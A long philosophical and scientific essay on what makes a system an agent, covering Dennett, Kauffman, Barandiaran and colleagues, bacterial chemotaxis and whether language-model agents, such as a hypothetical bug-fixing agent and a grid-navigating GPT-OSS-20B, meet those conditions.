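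Neither theory was designed to tell apart two identical ants. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) argues that the information inside two perfect copies cannot distinguish them, but interfering with them can. Poking one ant changes its future but need not change the other's. He develops the idea for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same fixed rule, and uses it to follow individuals as they split and merge. He proves that in one such grid, a square pattern with sides of q cells has become four separate individuals after q steps. A living example might be an ant colony that divides into two nests, which would become separate colonies once disturbances in one no longer reached the other.

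### Dennett's stances

All of these methods assume there is a fact about which systems are agents, and that a good enough measurement would find it. In Dennett's view, whether a system is an agent depends partly on how people explain it. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the state of the parts. From the design stance, one assumes the thing will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one works out what the thing ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer has little choice but to take the intentional stance, because she can't follow the electronics and probably doesn't know the program.

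An obvious objection is that one can take the intentional stance towards anything. Dennett's own example was a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Treating the lectern this way correctly predicts that it won't move, but anyone could have predicted that without mentioning beliefs. Dennett concluded that the stance is appropriate where it allows predictions we couldn't otherwise make. He didn't think this made agency a matter of taste, because the person using the stance doesn't decide whether it works for a given system.

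Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They described a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal it acts to achieve. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is one or the other, based only on its behaviour. They illustrated the method with paths of an object in a simple grid world.

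Suppose someone puts a lamp in ten different places, and each time an object moves left or right towards it. If the object is a device with a fixed table of ten left-or-right responses, and all 1,024 possible tables are equally likely, the chance of this behaviour is 1 in 1,024. If it is an agent that always heads for its target, and the target is equally likely to be any of eight things in the room, including the lamp, the chance is 1 in 8. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the odds are now 128 to 1 in favour of an agent.

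But the object could be Braitenberg's light-following vehicle. If the list of possible devices includes "turn towards the light" with a probability of 1 in 8, the two explanations are about equally good. The calculation is useful because people have to state their assumptions to do it, and a long enough record of behaviour can outweigh many of those assumptions. But it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. In those cases, the result depends on which descriptions one considered simple or likely at the start. Orseau, McGill and Legg accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

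### Is agency frame-dependent?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. They divide Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition into four conditions: individuality, being the source of one's own actions, having goals or norms, and adapting one's behaviour to them. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice they regard as arbitrary.

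Judging individuality requires choosing a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from Niels Bohr, in which a woman holds a stick that may count as part of her or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include all the layers of a neural network or only the last few, and quantities such as the program's best policy change with the choice. This is convincing, but it may show only that there are several systems to consider. The woman and the woman with her stick could each be an agent, regardless of which one we choose to discuss. Abel and colleagues recognise that this condition may be different from the others, and they don't want their argument to rest on it alone.

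Whether a system counts as the source of an action depends on the choice of variables. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the source of the wall's movement is outside the wall, whereas a bird's wingbeats seem to originate in the bird. Zachary Kenton and his colleagues have a method for finding agents in a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which, and they note that its results depend on the variables in the model. Abel and colleagues infer that two plausible sets of variables can give opposite answers about whether an action originates in the system. That is surely possible, but one of the sets may have left out something important, and such an omission wouldn't make the source of the action itself relative to the variables.

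The argument about goals is probably the most persuasive. One can describe a broken thermostat that always gives the same output as having the goal of producing that output, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises in mathematical work on inferring a system's goals from its behaviour. A system indifferent to everything has no reason to prefer one action to another, so indifference is consistent with any behaviour. Researchers have to add some principle, such as a preference for simpler goals, to rule out such explanations. But Abel and colleagues say that behaviour leaves goals undetermined "without intervention", which suggests that experiments could narrow the possibilities. Even if they couldn't, a lack of evidence about a system's goals would not prove that it has none of its own.

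Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, since its output changes with the input, but not if only a change in its rule counts. Kagan and colleagues' three classes of information processing face the same difficulty, because one can describe a system with changing rules as a larger system with fixed rules.

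Abel and colleagues conclude that agency must be frame-dependent, because being an agent means meeting all four conditions. This doesn't quite follow. They claim that for many or nearly all systems, whether the system meets each condition depends on the frame, but not that every system can meet or fail the conditions in every combination. A cat might meet all four in any frame that a biologist would take seriously, and a rock might fail at least one in all of those frames. The argument works much better for thermostats and simple programs, whose agency people already disagree about.

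Kagan and colleagues reply in a footnote that frame-dependence would make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and so no longer an objective feature. Even if this is a drawback of the view, it isn't a reason to think any of the four premises false. It may not be a drawback at all, because something can be both relative and objective. A train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from another train, but neither measurement depends on anyone's opinion.

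Physicists have a precise definition of a frame and exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues have yet to provide either for agency. They describe a mathematical definition of agent frames as a next step and leave open how to choose a good frame. They mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible basis for the choice, which would bring them close to Dennett. If some frames are better than others, the choice isn't entirely arbitrary.

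### Does everything compute?

If we describe systems loosely enough, it becomes hard to find anything that doesn't process information. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him must contain some pattern of moving molecules that matches the structure of the word-processing program WordStar.

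Over four seconds, a thermostat's heating is off, on, on and off, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states. If the rock's first and fourth states count as "off" and its second and third as "on", it has gone through the same sequence as the thermostat. A similar list of labels would match the rock to any other machine over the same period.

The usual answer, which David Chalmers worked out in detail, is that a machine's rules also cover what it would have done in other circumstances. If the room had been cold in the first second, the thermostat would have turned the heating on. Someone made the list of labels afterwards to fit what had already happened, so it doesn't cover what the rock would have done in other circumstances. An object implements a program only if the mapping identifies the object's states in advance and those states would follow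 one another correctly for every input. Chalmers also requires the parts of the program's states to correspond to separate parts of the object, since otherwise a clock with a dial could still satisfy the rules of many simple machines.

Chalmers's condition excludes rocks and walls, but it can still allow more than one description of what a system computes. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. If high means "true", the circuit computes *and*, because the output is true only when both inputs are. The same circuit computes *or* if high means "false", because the output is then false only when both inputs are. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input, so the condition doesn't determine which function the circuit computes.

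Definitions of agency that use measures of information avoid this last problem, since relabelling states doesn't change how much information they carry. The circuit's output has the same mutual information with its inputs under either description, and an agent in the corner of a maze has an empowerment of 1.58 bits however the squares are labelled. Labelling the rock's states gives it no empowerment, because it has no actions to vary. Choosing different physical variables, such as measuring one ant instead of two, can still change the result.

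## Whether an agent must be alive

A mouse and a toy car in the same corner of a maze have the same empowerment if they can make the same moves and sense their location equally well. But the mouse will die if it never finds food, whereas the car will only stop when its battery runs out. Many biologists and philosophers think this difference matters to whether something is an agent. In robotics, as the John Templeton Foundation notes, people sometimes count any system that acts in response to its surroundings as an agent, but biologists typically require more. Sonia Sultan and her colleagues, for example, define agency in a way that requires an agent to take part in its own persistence and maintenance. If something like this is right, information processing alone is not sufficient for agency.

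### Kauffman's autonomous agent

People naturally say that a bacterium swimming towards sugar is going to get food, and so that it acts on its own behalf. In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Stuart Kauffman (2003) asks what a physical system must be like for this to be true. He answers that an autonomous agent reproduces itself and performs at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

An engine performs a work cycle. Hot gas expands and pushes a piston out by itself, but something has to push the piston back before the engine can start again. According to a report by NMSR (2002) of a talk by Kauffman, he excluded crystals because they reproduce without doing work, and he did not count DNA on its own as an agent either. A car engine does not qualify because it performs work cycles but makes no new engines.

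Kauffman illustrates the definition with an imaginary chemical system. At its centre is a short strand of DNA with the six bases CCGCGG. In DNA, C pairs with G, and paired strands run in opposite directions, so this strand can hold the shorter pieces CCG and CGG side by side. The system then works like this:

1. The strand joins the two pieces. Together they spell CCGCGG, so the product is a copy of the strand. Left to itself, this reaction would settle into an equilibrium in which strands broke up as fast as they formed.
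2. To get beyond equilibrium, the system couples the joining to the breakdown of pyrophosphate, a molecule made of two linked phosphates. The breakdown releases energy, which drives the production of extra strands.
3. Light restores the pyrophosphate. It excites an electron, and when the electron falls back, the energy it gives up links the phosphates again. One of the short DNA pieces speeds up this step.
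4. Two chemical signals keep the steps in order. Free phosphate makes the strand better at joining pieces, so copying happens in a burst. Pyrophosphate blocks the reaction that produces it, so recharging waits until the supply has run down.

The system takes in DNA pieces and light and uses them to make more of itself. Kauffman reports that he and his colleagues wrote equations for it and that it behaves as described. Chemists had already made self-copying molecules and molecular motors, but nobody had combined them in one system.

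This example involves information, since the strand's sequence determines what it copies and the phosphate acts as a signal. But Kauffman denies that information, matter, energy or entropy alone captures what a cell does. He follows the chemist Peter Atkins in defining work as a constrained release of energy. An engine's cylinder, for example, makes hot gas push in one direction instead of spreading in all directions. Someone had to do work to build the cylinder, but a cell builds its own membranes and enzymes, which channel its chemical energy. It uses some of that energy to build more of them, until it has made a second cell.

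Kauffman later extended the definition with the philosopher Philip Clayton. *Propagating Organization* (Kauffman, Logan and colleagues, 2006) explains that an agent must also build a boundary around itself, tell food from poison, and have at least one choice of action, such as whether to flee. The DNA system has no boundary and cannot flee, so it no longer qualifies. These additions make information processing necessary for agency, because telling food from poison requires a signal that guides action, but it is only one of several conditions.

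Reproduction is the hardest of the conditions to justify. Mules are almost always sterile, yet a mule can walk to a trough and drink. Its cells reproduce, but it is the whole mule that walks to the trough. Kauffman says that definitions are useful or useless, not true or false, and he suspects that his definition of an agent might also be an adequate definition of life. If it is, agents are alive by definition, so the definition can't be evidence that an agent must be alive.

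### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde do not require an agent to reproduce. They start from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm, and derive three conditions for agency from that idea.

The *individuality* condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by making its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer form one "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

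*Interactional asymmetry* means that the agent is the source of what it does. One might think that the source is whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still steers. Statistical measures of influence also have trouble. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in nearly the same way for most of the descent, and gravity dominates both movements. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for the system that changes the terms of the interaction:

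$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. In the third, the agent changes some of those conditions, p, during some period T. Before the dive, the diver presses on solid rock. With a few muscle movements, she replaces that interaction with free fall, and neither the rock nor the air does anything comparable to her. The paper concedes that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, much as one can describe a changing rule as a fixed rule with a changing state.

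The third condition is *normativity*, which means that an agent regulates its activity by a norm that comes from the agent itself. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they aren't actions, because they aren't directed at anything and can't succeed or fail. All three conditions must hold together. When a mother cat keeps her kitten warm, the kitten is an individual and warmth is good for it by its own standards, but the mother regulates the interaction, so the kitten is not acting as an agent. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

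One type of organisation is supposed to produce all three. Barandiaran and colleagues call a system *autonomous* if it is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. In a cell, for example, the membrane keeps chemicals together, and reactions among those chemicals rebuild the membrane. An autonomous system is an agent if it also adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going.

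### Closure, bacteria and viruses

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio give a similar account in their book *Biological Autonomy* (2015). Their basic unit is the constraint, which channels a process without being used up by it, as a blood vessel directs the flow of blood. An organism achieves *closure* when its constraints produce and maintain one another. Agency is the part of this organisation that deals with the outside world. *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Moreno and Etxeberria 2005) argues that in the simplest natural agents, building oneself and acting on the environment are two aspects of one organisation, because the agent's movements are part of its metabolism.

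On this account, bacteria are agents but viruses are not. Outside a cell, a virus particle has no metabolism and can't repair its coat. Some viruses that infect bacteria inject their genes under pressure, which looks like an action, but the previous host supplied the energy when the particle was packed, and the virus can't restore the pressure afterwards. Viruses also rely on a host's machinery to make copies of themselves.

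However, *Viruses as Living Systems* argues that viruses can fit the definition of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, although biologists developed that theory for cells. The argument is more plausible if one identifies the virus with the infected cell, as some biologists do, because that cell has a working metabolism that now makes viruses. But then the agent would be the infected cell. The particles that leave it would be more like seeds, except that they can't grow their own metabolism and have to use a host cell's.

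### The argument from norms

The case for requiring more than information processing can be set out in four steps:

1. An agent can succeed or fail by a standard of its own.
2. A system has a standard of its own only if something is at stake for it.
3. Something is at stake for a system only if its continued existence depends on what it does.
4. Therefore an agent must be a system that maintains itself.

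The first premise explains why planets aren't agents, since a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of motion. A guided missile can miss, but many philosophers would say it fails only by its makers' standard. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda calls the goals of missiles and thermostats derivative, because a designer chose them, and reserves agency for systems whose goals are intrinsic.

This can't depend only on who made the system. If chemists built a bacterium from scratch, it would need sugar as much as any other bacterium, whatever the chemists wanted from it. The missile, by contrast, gains nothing from hitting its target, since the impact destroys it. Holland's classifier system is a milder case, since an empty reservoir does it no harm. These examples support the second premise, or at least show why people find it attractive.

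The third premise is much weaker. A candle flame maintains itself, since its heat melts the wax and draws fuel up the wick, but it would be strange to say that anything is at stake for a flame. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude the flame because it does not adjust how it interacts with its surroundings. But if continuing to burn isn't good for a flame, it is unclear why the ability to adjust would make it good. A system's organisation implies only that it must do certain things *if* it is to continue. Kauffman acknowledges this gap, saying that his own definition jumps from facts to values "definitionally".

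An agent's standards also probably don't always concern its existence. A paralysed woman whose nurses and machines meet all her bodily needs could play chess by moving a cursor with signals from her brain. She would want to win and could fail, but her survival wouldn't depend on any of her moves. Barandiaran and colleagues can account for this case because they don't restrict self-maintenance to the body. Habits and patterns of brain activity can also sustain themselves and have their own norms.

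This accounts for the chess player, but raises the question of whose norms they are. A smoking habit sustains itself, because each cigarette strengthens the craving that leads to the next. If that gives the habit a norm, a smoker who is trying to quit is violating it, even though she is succeeding by her own standards. And if self-sustaining patterns of activity are enough for norms, a machine might have them without anything like a metabolism.

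Fulda makes a different objection, that Moreno and Mossio's account shows how an agent is built but doesn't use the agent's goals to explain its behaviour. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left if the gazelle jumps left and right if it jumps right. An amoeba hunting other microbes shows the same pattern, using entirely different machinery. The goal of catching prey explains what the two have in common, which a description of muscles or membranes would miss. Fulda wants to identify agents by this pattern of behaviour and then use their organisation to explain how they produce it. But a missile also turns left when its target does, so the pattern alone can't show that the cheetah's goal is its own, and organisation may be needed to show that too.

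Some critics doubt that biologists need any of this. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne reject the claim that ordinary mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain the agency of organisms, and find no support for it in current biology. The philosopher Samir Okasha told Quanta Magazine (2026) that "agency" often seems to be a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions. He distinguishes organisms that really are agents from those that merely act as if they were. If bacteria merely act as if they were agents, the argument from norms may still hold, but it won't apply to bacteria.

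### What a bacterium does with information

Biologists have measured the information that *E. coli* uses when it swims towards food. The bacterium swims straight for about a second, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims again. It is too small to reliably compare the concentrations of food at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, and swims for longer before tumbling if the concentration is rising. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that, for the bacterium, there is no gradient in space, only a concentration that rises or falls over time.

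Henry Mattingly, Keita Kamino, Benjamin Machta and Thierry Emonet published the measurements in *Escherichia coli chemotaxis is information limited* (2021). They first calculated the fastest a cell could climb a chemical gradient, given the rate at which it obtains information. To find that rate, they attached fluorescent labels to two proteins in the cell's signalling pathway, so that the light from the labels changed with the pathway's activity. They then exposed cells to small changes in concentration and recorded both the typical response and the random fluctuations around it. They also tracked swimming cells to measure their actual climbing speed.

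In shallow gradients the cells obtained only about 0.01 bits per second. A sensor that indicates whether food lies to the left or right supplies 0.01 bits if it is correct about 56% of the time, and a system that followed it would make net progress at about 12% of its speed. The bacteria climbed at more than half the maximum speed possible with the information they obtained, even though some of it was irrelevant to climbing and some never reached the motors. In later work, the same group found that an ideal sensor that registered every arriving molecule would obtain about a hundred times as much information.

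These results count against any view that measures agency by the amount of information a system handles. A phone camera records millions of bits per second and is not an agent, while *E. coli*, the standard example of a minimal agent, uses only a hundredth of a bit. The results also show that information matters, since a cell with less of it could not climb as fast. But the comparison with a limit depends on what the cell is supposed to be doing. The biologists could call some of the information irrelevant because they took climbing to be the task, an assumption that does not come from the mathematics of information.

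*E. coli* swims towards methyl-aspartate, a common laboratory chemical, just as it does towards food, although it can't feed on it. This is a difficulty for Barandiaran and colleagues, who require an agent's adjustments to contribute to its maintenance. Strictly, the bacterium would not be an agent in this interaction, but it seems better to say that it acts and makes a mistake. They could allow this by asking what such adjustments normally contribute, though what is normal for a bacterium may depend on its evolutionary history.

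Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that a system has agency to the degree that larger structures inside it direct smaller ones. A food gradient takes over some of this direction, so they conclude that a bacterium has *more* agency when there is no gradient and it wanders aimlessly. Moreno and Mossio would probably deny that the wandering is agency, since it doesn't help the bacterium maintain itself. Dung beetles use polarised light in the sky to leave a dung pile in a straight line, and Babcock and McShea likewise hold that beetles whose view of the sky is blocked gain agency, even though they get lost.

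Babcock and McShea consider this a virtue of their view, because it means an organism can have too much agency. But their view seems to confuse control with freedom from influence. The gradient affects the bacterium's path only because the bacterium has a pathway that detects it and changes how long the cell swims. A driver who reads the road signs is no less an agent than one who ignores them. Still, their view shows that one can locate agency inside a system without requiring the system to be alive, since they attribute a little agency to hurricanes.

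### Whether agency is computational

Kauffman and some of his colleagues go further than the argument from norms and deny that organisms' agency is a kind of computation. Their argument begins with evolution. They say the lungs of land animals evolved from the swim bladders of fish, which contained air and so happened to be suitable for breathing. They believe nobody could have listed every such use in advance. Shannon's entropy requires a list of possibilities with a probability for each, so they conclude that it cannot describe the information in evolution.

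In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman applied this reasoning to individual organisms. An organism can find new uses for the things around it, but they argue that an algorithm can only work with possibilities someone has defined beforehand. Jaeger and other colleagues added in 2024 that an organism must pick out what is relevant in its surroundings before it has a well-defined problem to solve, and that no algorithm could do this in general.

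A program that finds a new use for a screwdriver needn't contain a list of every use, which probably nobody could write. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary program that they had used to design an electronic oscillator. One of the resulting circuits produced its oscillations by picking up radio signals from a nearby computer, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, although nobody had given the program any information about aerials.

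Kauffman could reply that the novelty came from the physical circuit, not the program. That seems fair, but the swim bladder's usefulness for breathing was also a physical fact that no fish had to work out. So the argument may show that finding new uses requires a body in a world with unlisted possibilities, but it doesn't show that what happens inside the body isn't computation. A bacterium climbing a gradient also doesn't have to discover any new uses.

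By Kauffman's own account, it is also uncertain whether "no algorithm could do this" follows from "nobody can list the possibilities". In 2003, he said he did not know whether his claim about evolution was mathematical or empirical. He suggested that it might be related to programs whose results nobody can discover faster than by running them. Such programs are unpredictable, but everything they do is computation.

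### Agents made of anything

The opposing view is that whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on what it is made of or whether it sustains itself. Floridi and Sanders' conditions, for example, concern only how a system responds to stimuli and changes its states and rules, so a program that learns to play draughts can meet them at a suitable level of abstraction. Their "autonomy" is much weaker than Barandiaran and colleagues' because it requires a system only to do something unprompted, not to sustain itself.

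Kagan and colleagues' classes of information processing also apply to any material, but their position is easier to reconcile with the argument from norms, because they claim only to have found a necessary condition and could accept self-maintenance as another. *E. coli* is hard to place in their classes. When the concentration stays high, chemical changes to the cell's receptors gradually reset their sensitivity. The cell uses these changes to remember the recent concentration. If someone froze them, the receptors would respond only to the present concentration. By the freezing test described earlier, this pathway therefore belongs in Class II, with the ideal memristor, although one could call the resetting a change of rule, which would put the bacterium in Class III.

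Floridi and Sanders would have to reject a premise of the argument from norms, most obviously the first. They can say that a draughts program fails when it loses, and that it doesn't matter whose standard this is. That is reasonable if we call something an agent in order to predict it or to hold someone responsible for what it does. It is less satisfying for anyone who agrees with Franklin and Graesser that an agent pursues its own agenda, because the draughts program would learn to lose just as well.

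### Life or only self-maintenance

Even if the argument from norms succeeds, it shows only that agents must maintain themselves, which is not obviously the same as being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, requires organisational closure and an internal goal, and says that "so far only organisms demonstrate both", which leaves open the possibility that something else could do so later. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, similarly distinguishes the simplest known agent from the simplest possible one, which might be synthetic.

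The conclusion that an agent must be alive depends on the further premise that only living things maintain themselves. As a claim about what exists today, this may well be true, but an engineer could make it false by building a machine that maintains itself. If it is true by definition, because "alive" means self-maintaining in the right way, then any machine that maintained itself in that way would also be alive, and requiring agents to be alive would not exclude it.

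A protocell, a simple compartment resembling the first cells, is the most likely candidate to come close to agency. Self-production alone would let it persist only while conditions stayed steady. Barandiaran and Moreno argue in *Adaptivity* that a system also needs a regulatory subsystem to adapt. A simple example is a membrane pump that expels ions when too many accumulate, helping to keep the compartment from bursting. A protocell that made its own membrane and pumps would meet Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, though it would have almost no information about its surroundings.

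A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger keeps itself running, but someone has to replace its brushes when they wear out. Whether a system makes and repairs its own parts is a better test for separating organisms from machines than whether it can survive a pause. A robot can start again after a year with a flat battery, but some bacteria also survive for years as spores with hardly any metabolism.

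Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues took a step in this direction in *Robot Metabolism* (2025). Their robots consist of bars that connect at the ends. A robot can grow by taking in bars from its surroundings or from other robots, and can shed broken ones. It still depends on a factory for the bars, but dependence on ready-made parts can't be decisive, since people need vitamins they can't make. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition excludes these robots for another reason, which is that each process in an autonomous system must run down if isolated from the others, and a bar left on a shelf would last for years.

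It is hard to see why the fragility of the parts should matter so much. Suppose two robots behave alike, except that one has parts that rust within a week and constantly makes new ones, while the other is made of a better alloy and never needs to. Under the definition, only the first could be an agent, so improving the alloy would take away a robot's agency. Yet both robots can be destroyed, and both avoid a machine that would crush them. If agency depends on having something at stake, the danger of being crushed should count as well as the danger of falling apart. Machines could then be agents with much less than a metabolism, but the argument from norms would be less tied to biology than most of its supporters want.

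The accounts disagree least about bacteria and viruses. In the table below, the protocell makes its own membrane and pumps, but it doesn't divide or change its rules. The imaginary robot makes replacements for its decaying parts and learns from experience, but it doesn't build copies of itself. The authors discuss only some of these cases, so the other verdicts come from applying their criteria.

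| Account | Bacterium | Virus particle outside a cell | Protocell | Self-maintaining robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kauffman | Agent | Not an agent: no work cycle of its own | Not an agent: does not reproduce | Not an agent: does not reproduce |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Agent | Not an agent: does not maintain itself | Agent | Agent |
| Moreno and Mossio | Agent | Not an agent: no closure | Agent, if its constraints maintain one another | Agent, if its constraints maintain one another |
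| Babcock and McShea | Some agency | Very little, if any | Some agency | Possibly a lot, depending on its internal structure |
| Floridi and Sanders | Agent, if the level of abstraction includes changes in its receptors | Not an agent: cannot change its own rules | Not an agent: cannot change its own rules | Agent |
| Kagan and colleagues (necessary condition only) | Unclear: receptor changes may be memory or new rules | Fails the condition | Fails the condition | Meets the condition |

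## Whether language-model agents meet the conditions

Software companies sell systems that they call agents, which can work on a task for hours with little supervision. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Wong (2025) points out that writers on artificial agents tend to assume that such systems can act. To check this assumption against a specific case, suppose that an online shop keeps charging some customers twice, and its owner asks a language-model agent to find and fix the fault.

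### The loop

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, its weights, which training sets and which then stay fixed while the model works. The model takes in a stretch of text, the context, and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A computer picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. On its own, the model therefore only produces text. Miehling and colleagues describe an agent as a language model with access to tools, which determine both what it can do and what it can observe. An ordinary program connects the model to the tools:

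1. The program puts the owner's request, the agent's stored notes and a list of tools into the context.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one to search the shop's code for the word "charge".
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the context.
4. The model processes the longer context and writes another command. It might change a line of code and then make a test purchase.
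5. When the context is nearly full, the model writes its main findings to the notes file, and the program drops the oldest text.
6. The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished, or when it reaches a limit on time or money.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and gets by on written notes. They also warn that mistakes accumulate when no human is checking. If each step of a task were right 98% of the time and nothing corrected the mistakes, only about 13% of 100-step tasks would come out right. The shop's agent can do better because a test purchase may reveal a mistake in time to undo it.

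The agent therefore has some control over its surroundings. If it can write either of two versions of a line of code, and they lead to different test results, its empowerment is at least 1 bit. The agent also meets Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent's actions affect what it senses later.

### Fixed weights and changing notes

Whether the agent changes its own rules is less obvious. If c is the text in the context at step k, y is what the model writes and o is the result from the tool, then

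$$y_k \sim p_W(\cdot \mid c_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = U(c_k, y_k, o_k)$$

In the first part, the computer draws the model's output from probabilities that depend on the weights W and the context. U is the program's rule for adding new text and dropping old text.

If the whole context counts as input, the model has no memory, because the same text always gives the same probabilities whatever the model processed before. If the context belongs to the system and only the latest tool result counts as input, the system has memory, which puts it at least in Class II of Kagan and colleagues' classification. It reaches Class III, which they consider necessary for agency, only if its own activity changes its rules.

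Suppose the agent discovers that the shop's payment test fails at random about one time in five, and adds a note to repeat any failed payment test before acting on it. The next time the test fails, the agent repeats it. Without the note, it would have rewritten the code, so this looks like a change in the agent's rules. But W and U are fixed and only c changes, so one could also say that the rules stay the same, as Kagan and colleagues say of the ideal memristor.

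The freezing test, which checks what remains when some of a system's quantities stop changing, supports placing the agent in Class III. With its notes frozen, the agent would still have a memory, because new results would keep accumulating in its context, but it would lose a lasting way to revise how it handles those results. The notes therefore do much the same job as the variables that adjust the adaptive memristor's sensitivity. But another line in the notes might state a fact rather than a rule, such as "the shop uses two payment services", and the model processes both lines in the same way. Whether a run belongs in Class III therefore seems to depend partly on what the agent happens to write down.

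In their 2025 rating of language models, Miehling and colleagues distinguish three grades of adaptation. A language model has "contextual" adaptation because it adjusts to a conversation without changing its parameters. A robotic gripper that updates its parameters after successes and failures has "parametric" adaptation, and humans, who can change how they learn, have "reflective" adaptation. The rating covers the model alone, not a whole agent. An agent that notes that trial and error isn't working and switches to a systematic search shows something like reflective adaptation without parametric adaptation, so a higher grade may not require the one below it.

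### Reading a map out of a model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to see whether it represents its surroundings. The researchers gave the model square grids of 7 to 15 cells a side, written as text with one token per cell. The model had to reach a goal, one move at a time, without walking into walls.

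They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity what was in each cell. Before the model began its written reasoning, the better probe identified around 70% of cells correctly, reaching 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler probe identified only 39.1% on those grids, which suggests that the model encodes the information in a complicated way. The better probe usually labelled the cells containing the goal and the agent correctly, but often gave neighbouring cells the same label. Its top prediction for either location was off by less than two cells on average, even on the largest grids. Arghal and colleagues call the result a cognitive map.

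On average, 82.5% of the model's moves would have been the best available if this decoded map were right. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% would have been right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, though some wrong moves would match an imprecise map by chance. The moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map at every grid size. When Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible locations of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted better than the real grid, but allowing more locations also gives any move more chances to count as correct.

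A probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the model used the map, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in all layers at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Changing one layer at the tokens where the probes had found the map had no effect. They call these tests preliminary and leave open whether the map affects the model's moves. The question may be answerable, since earlier work they cite found that a small model trained on the board game Othello had a representation of the board that affected its output.

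Part of the question is easier to answer for the shop's agent, because some of its model of the shop is written in its notes in plain English. Someone could change "two payment services" to "one payment service" and see whether the agent stops checking the second. If it does, the agent uses a model of its environment in the sense Barzegar and colleagues require. Its general knowledge of how payment services work is in its weights, and testing how it uses that knowledge would be as hard as it was for the grids. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't help, because it doesn't show that an agent uses the world model it encodes.

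### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues also measured whether the model behaved as if it had a goal. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on grids without obstacles to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply relying on a habit such as moving right.

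A decline with difficulty could reflect limited ability, so the experiments with keys are more revealing. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.

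The researchers also looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. Using activity from before the model wrote its reasoning, the decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. Using activity from after the reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time but did worse than before on sequences of five or more. Random guessing would get one move right 25% of the time and five in a row about 0.1% of the time. Beating chance is a low standard because routes often continue in a straight line, but the results suggest that the model's activity contains rough plans before it writes anything.

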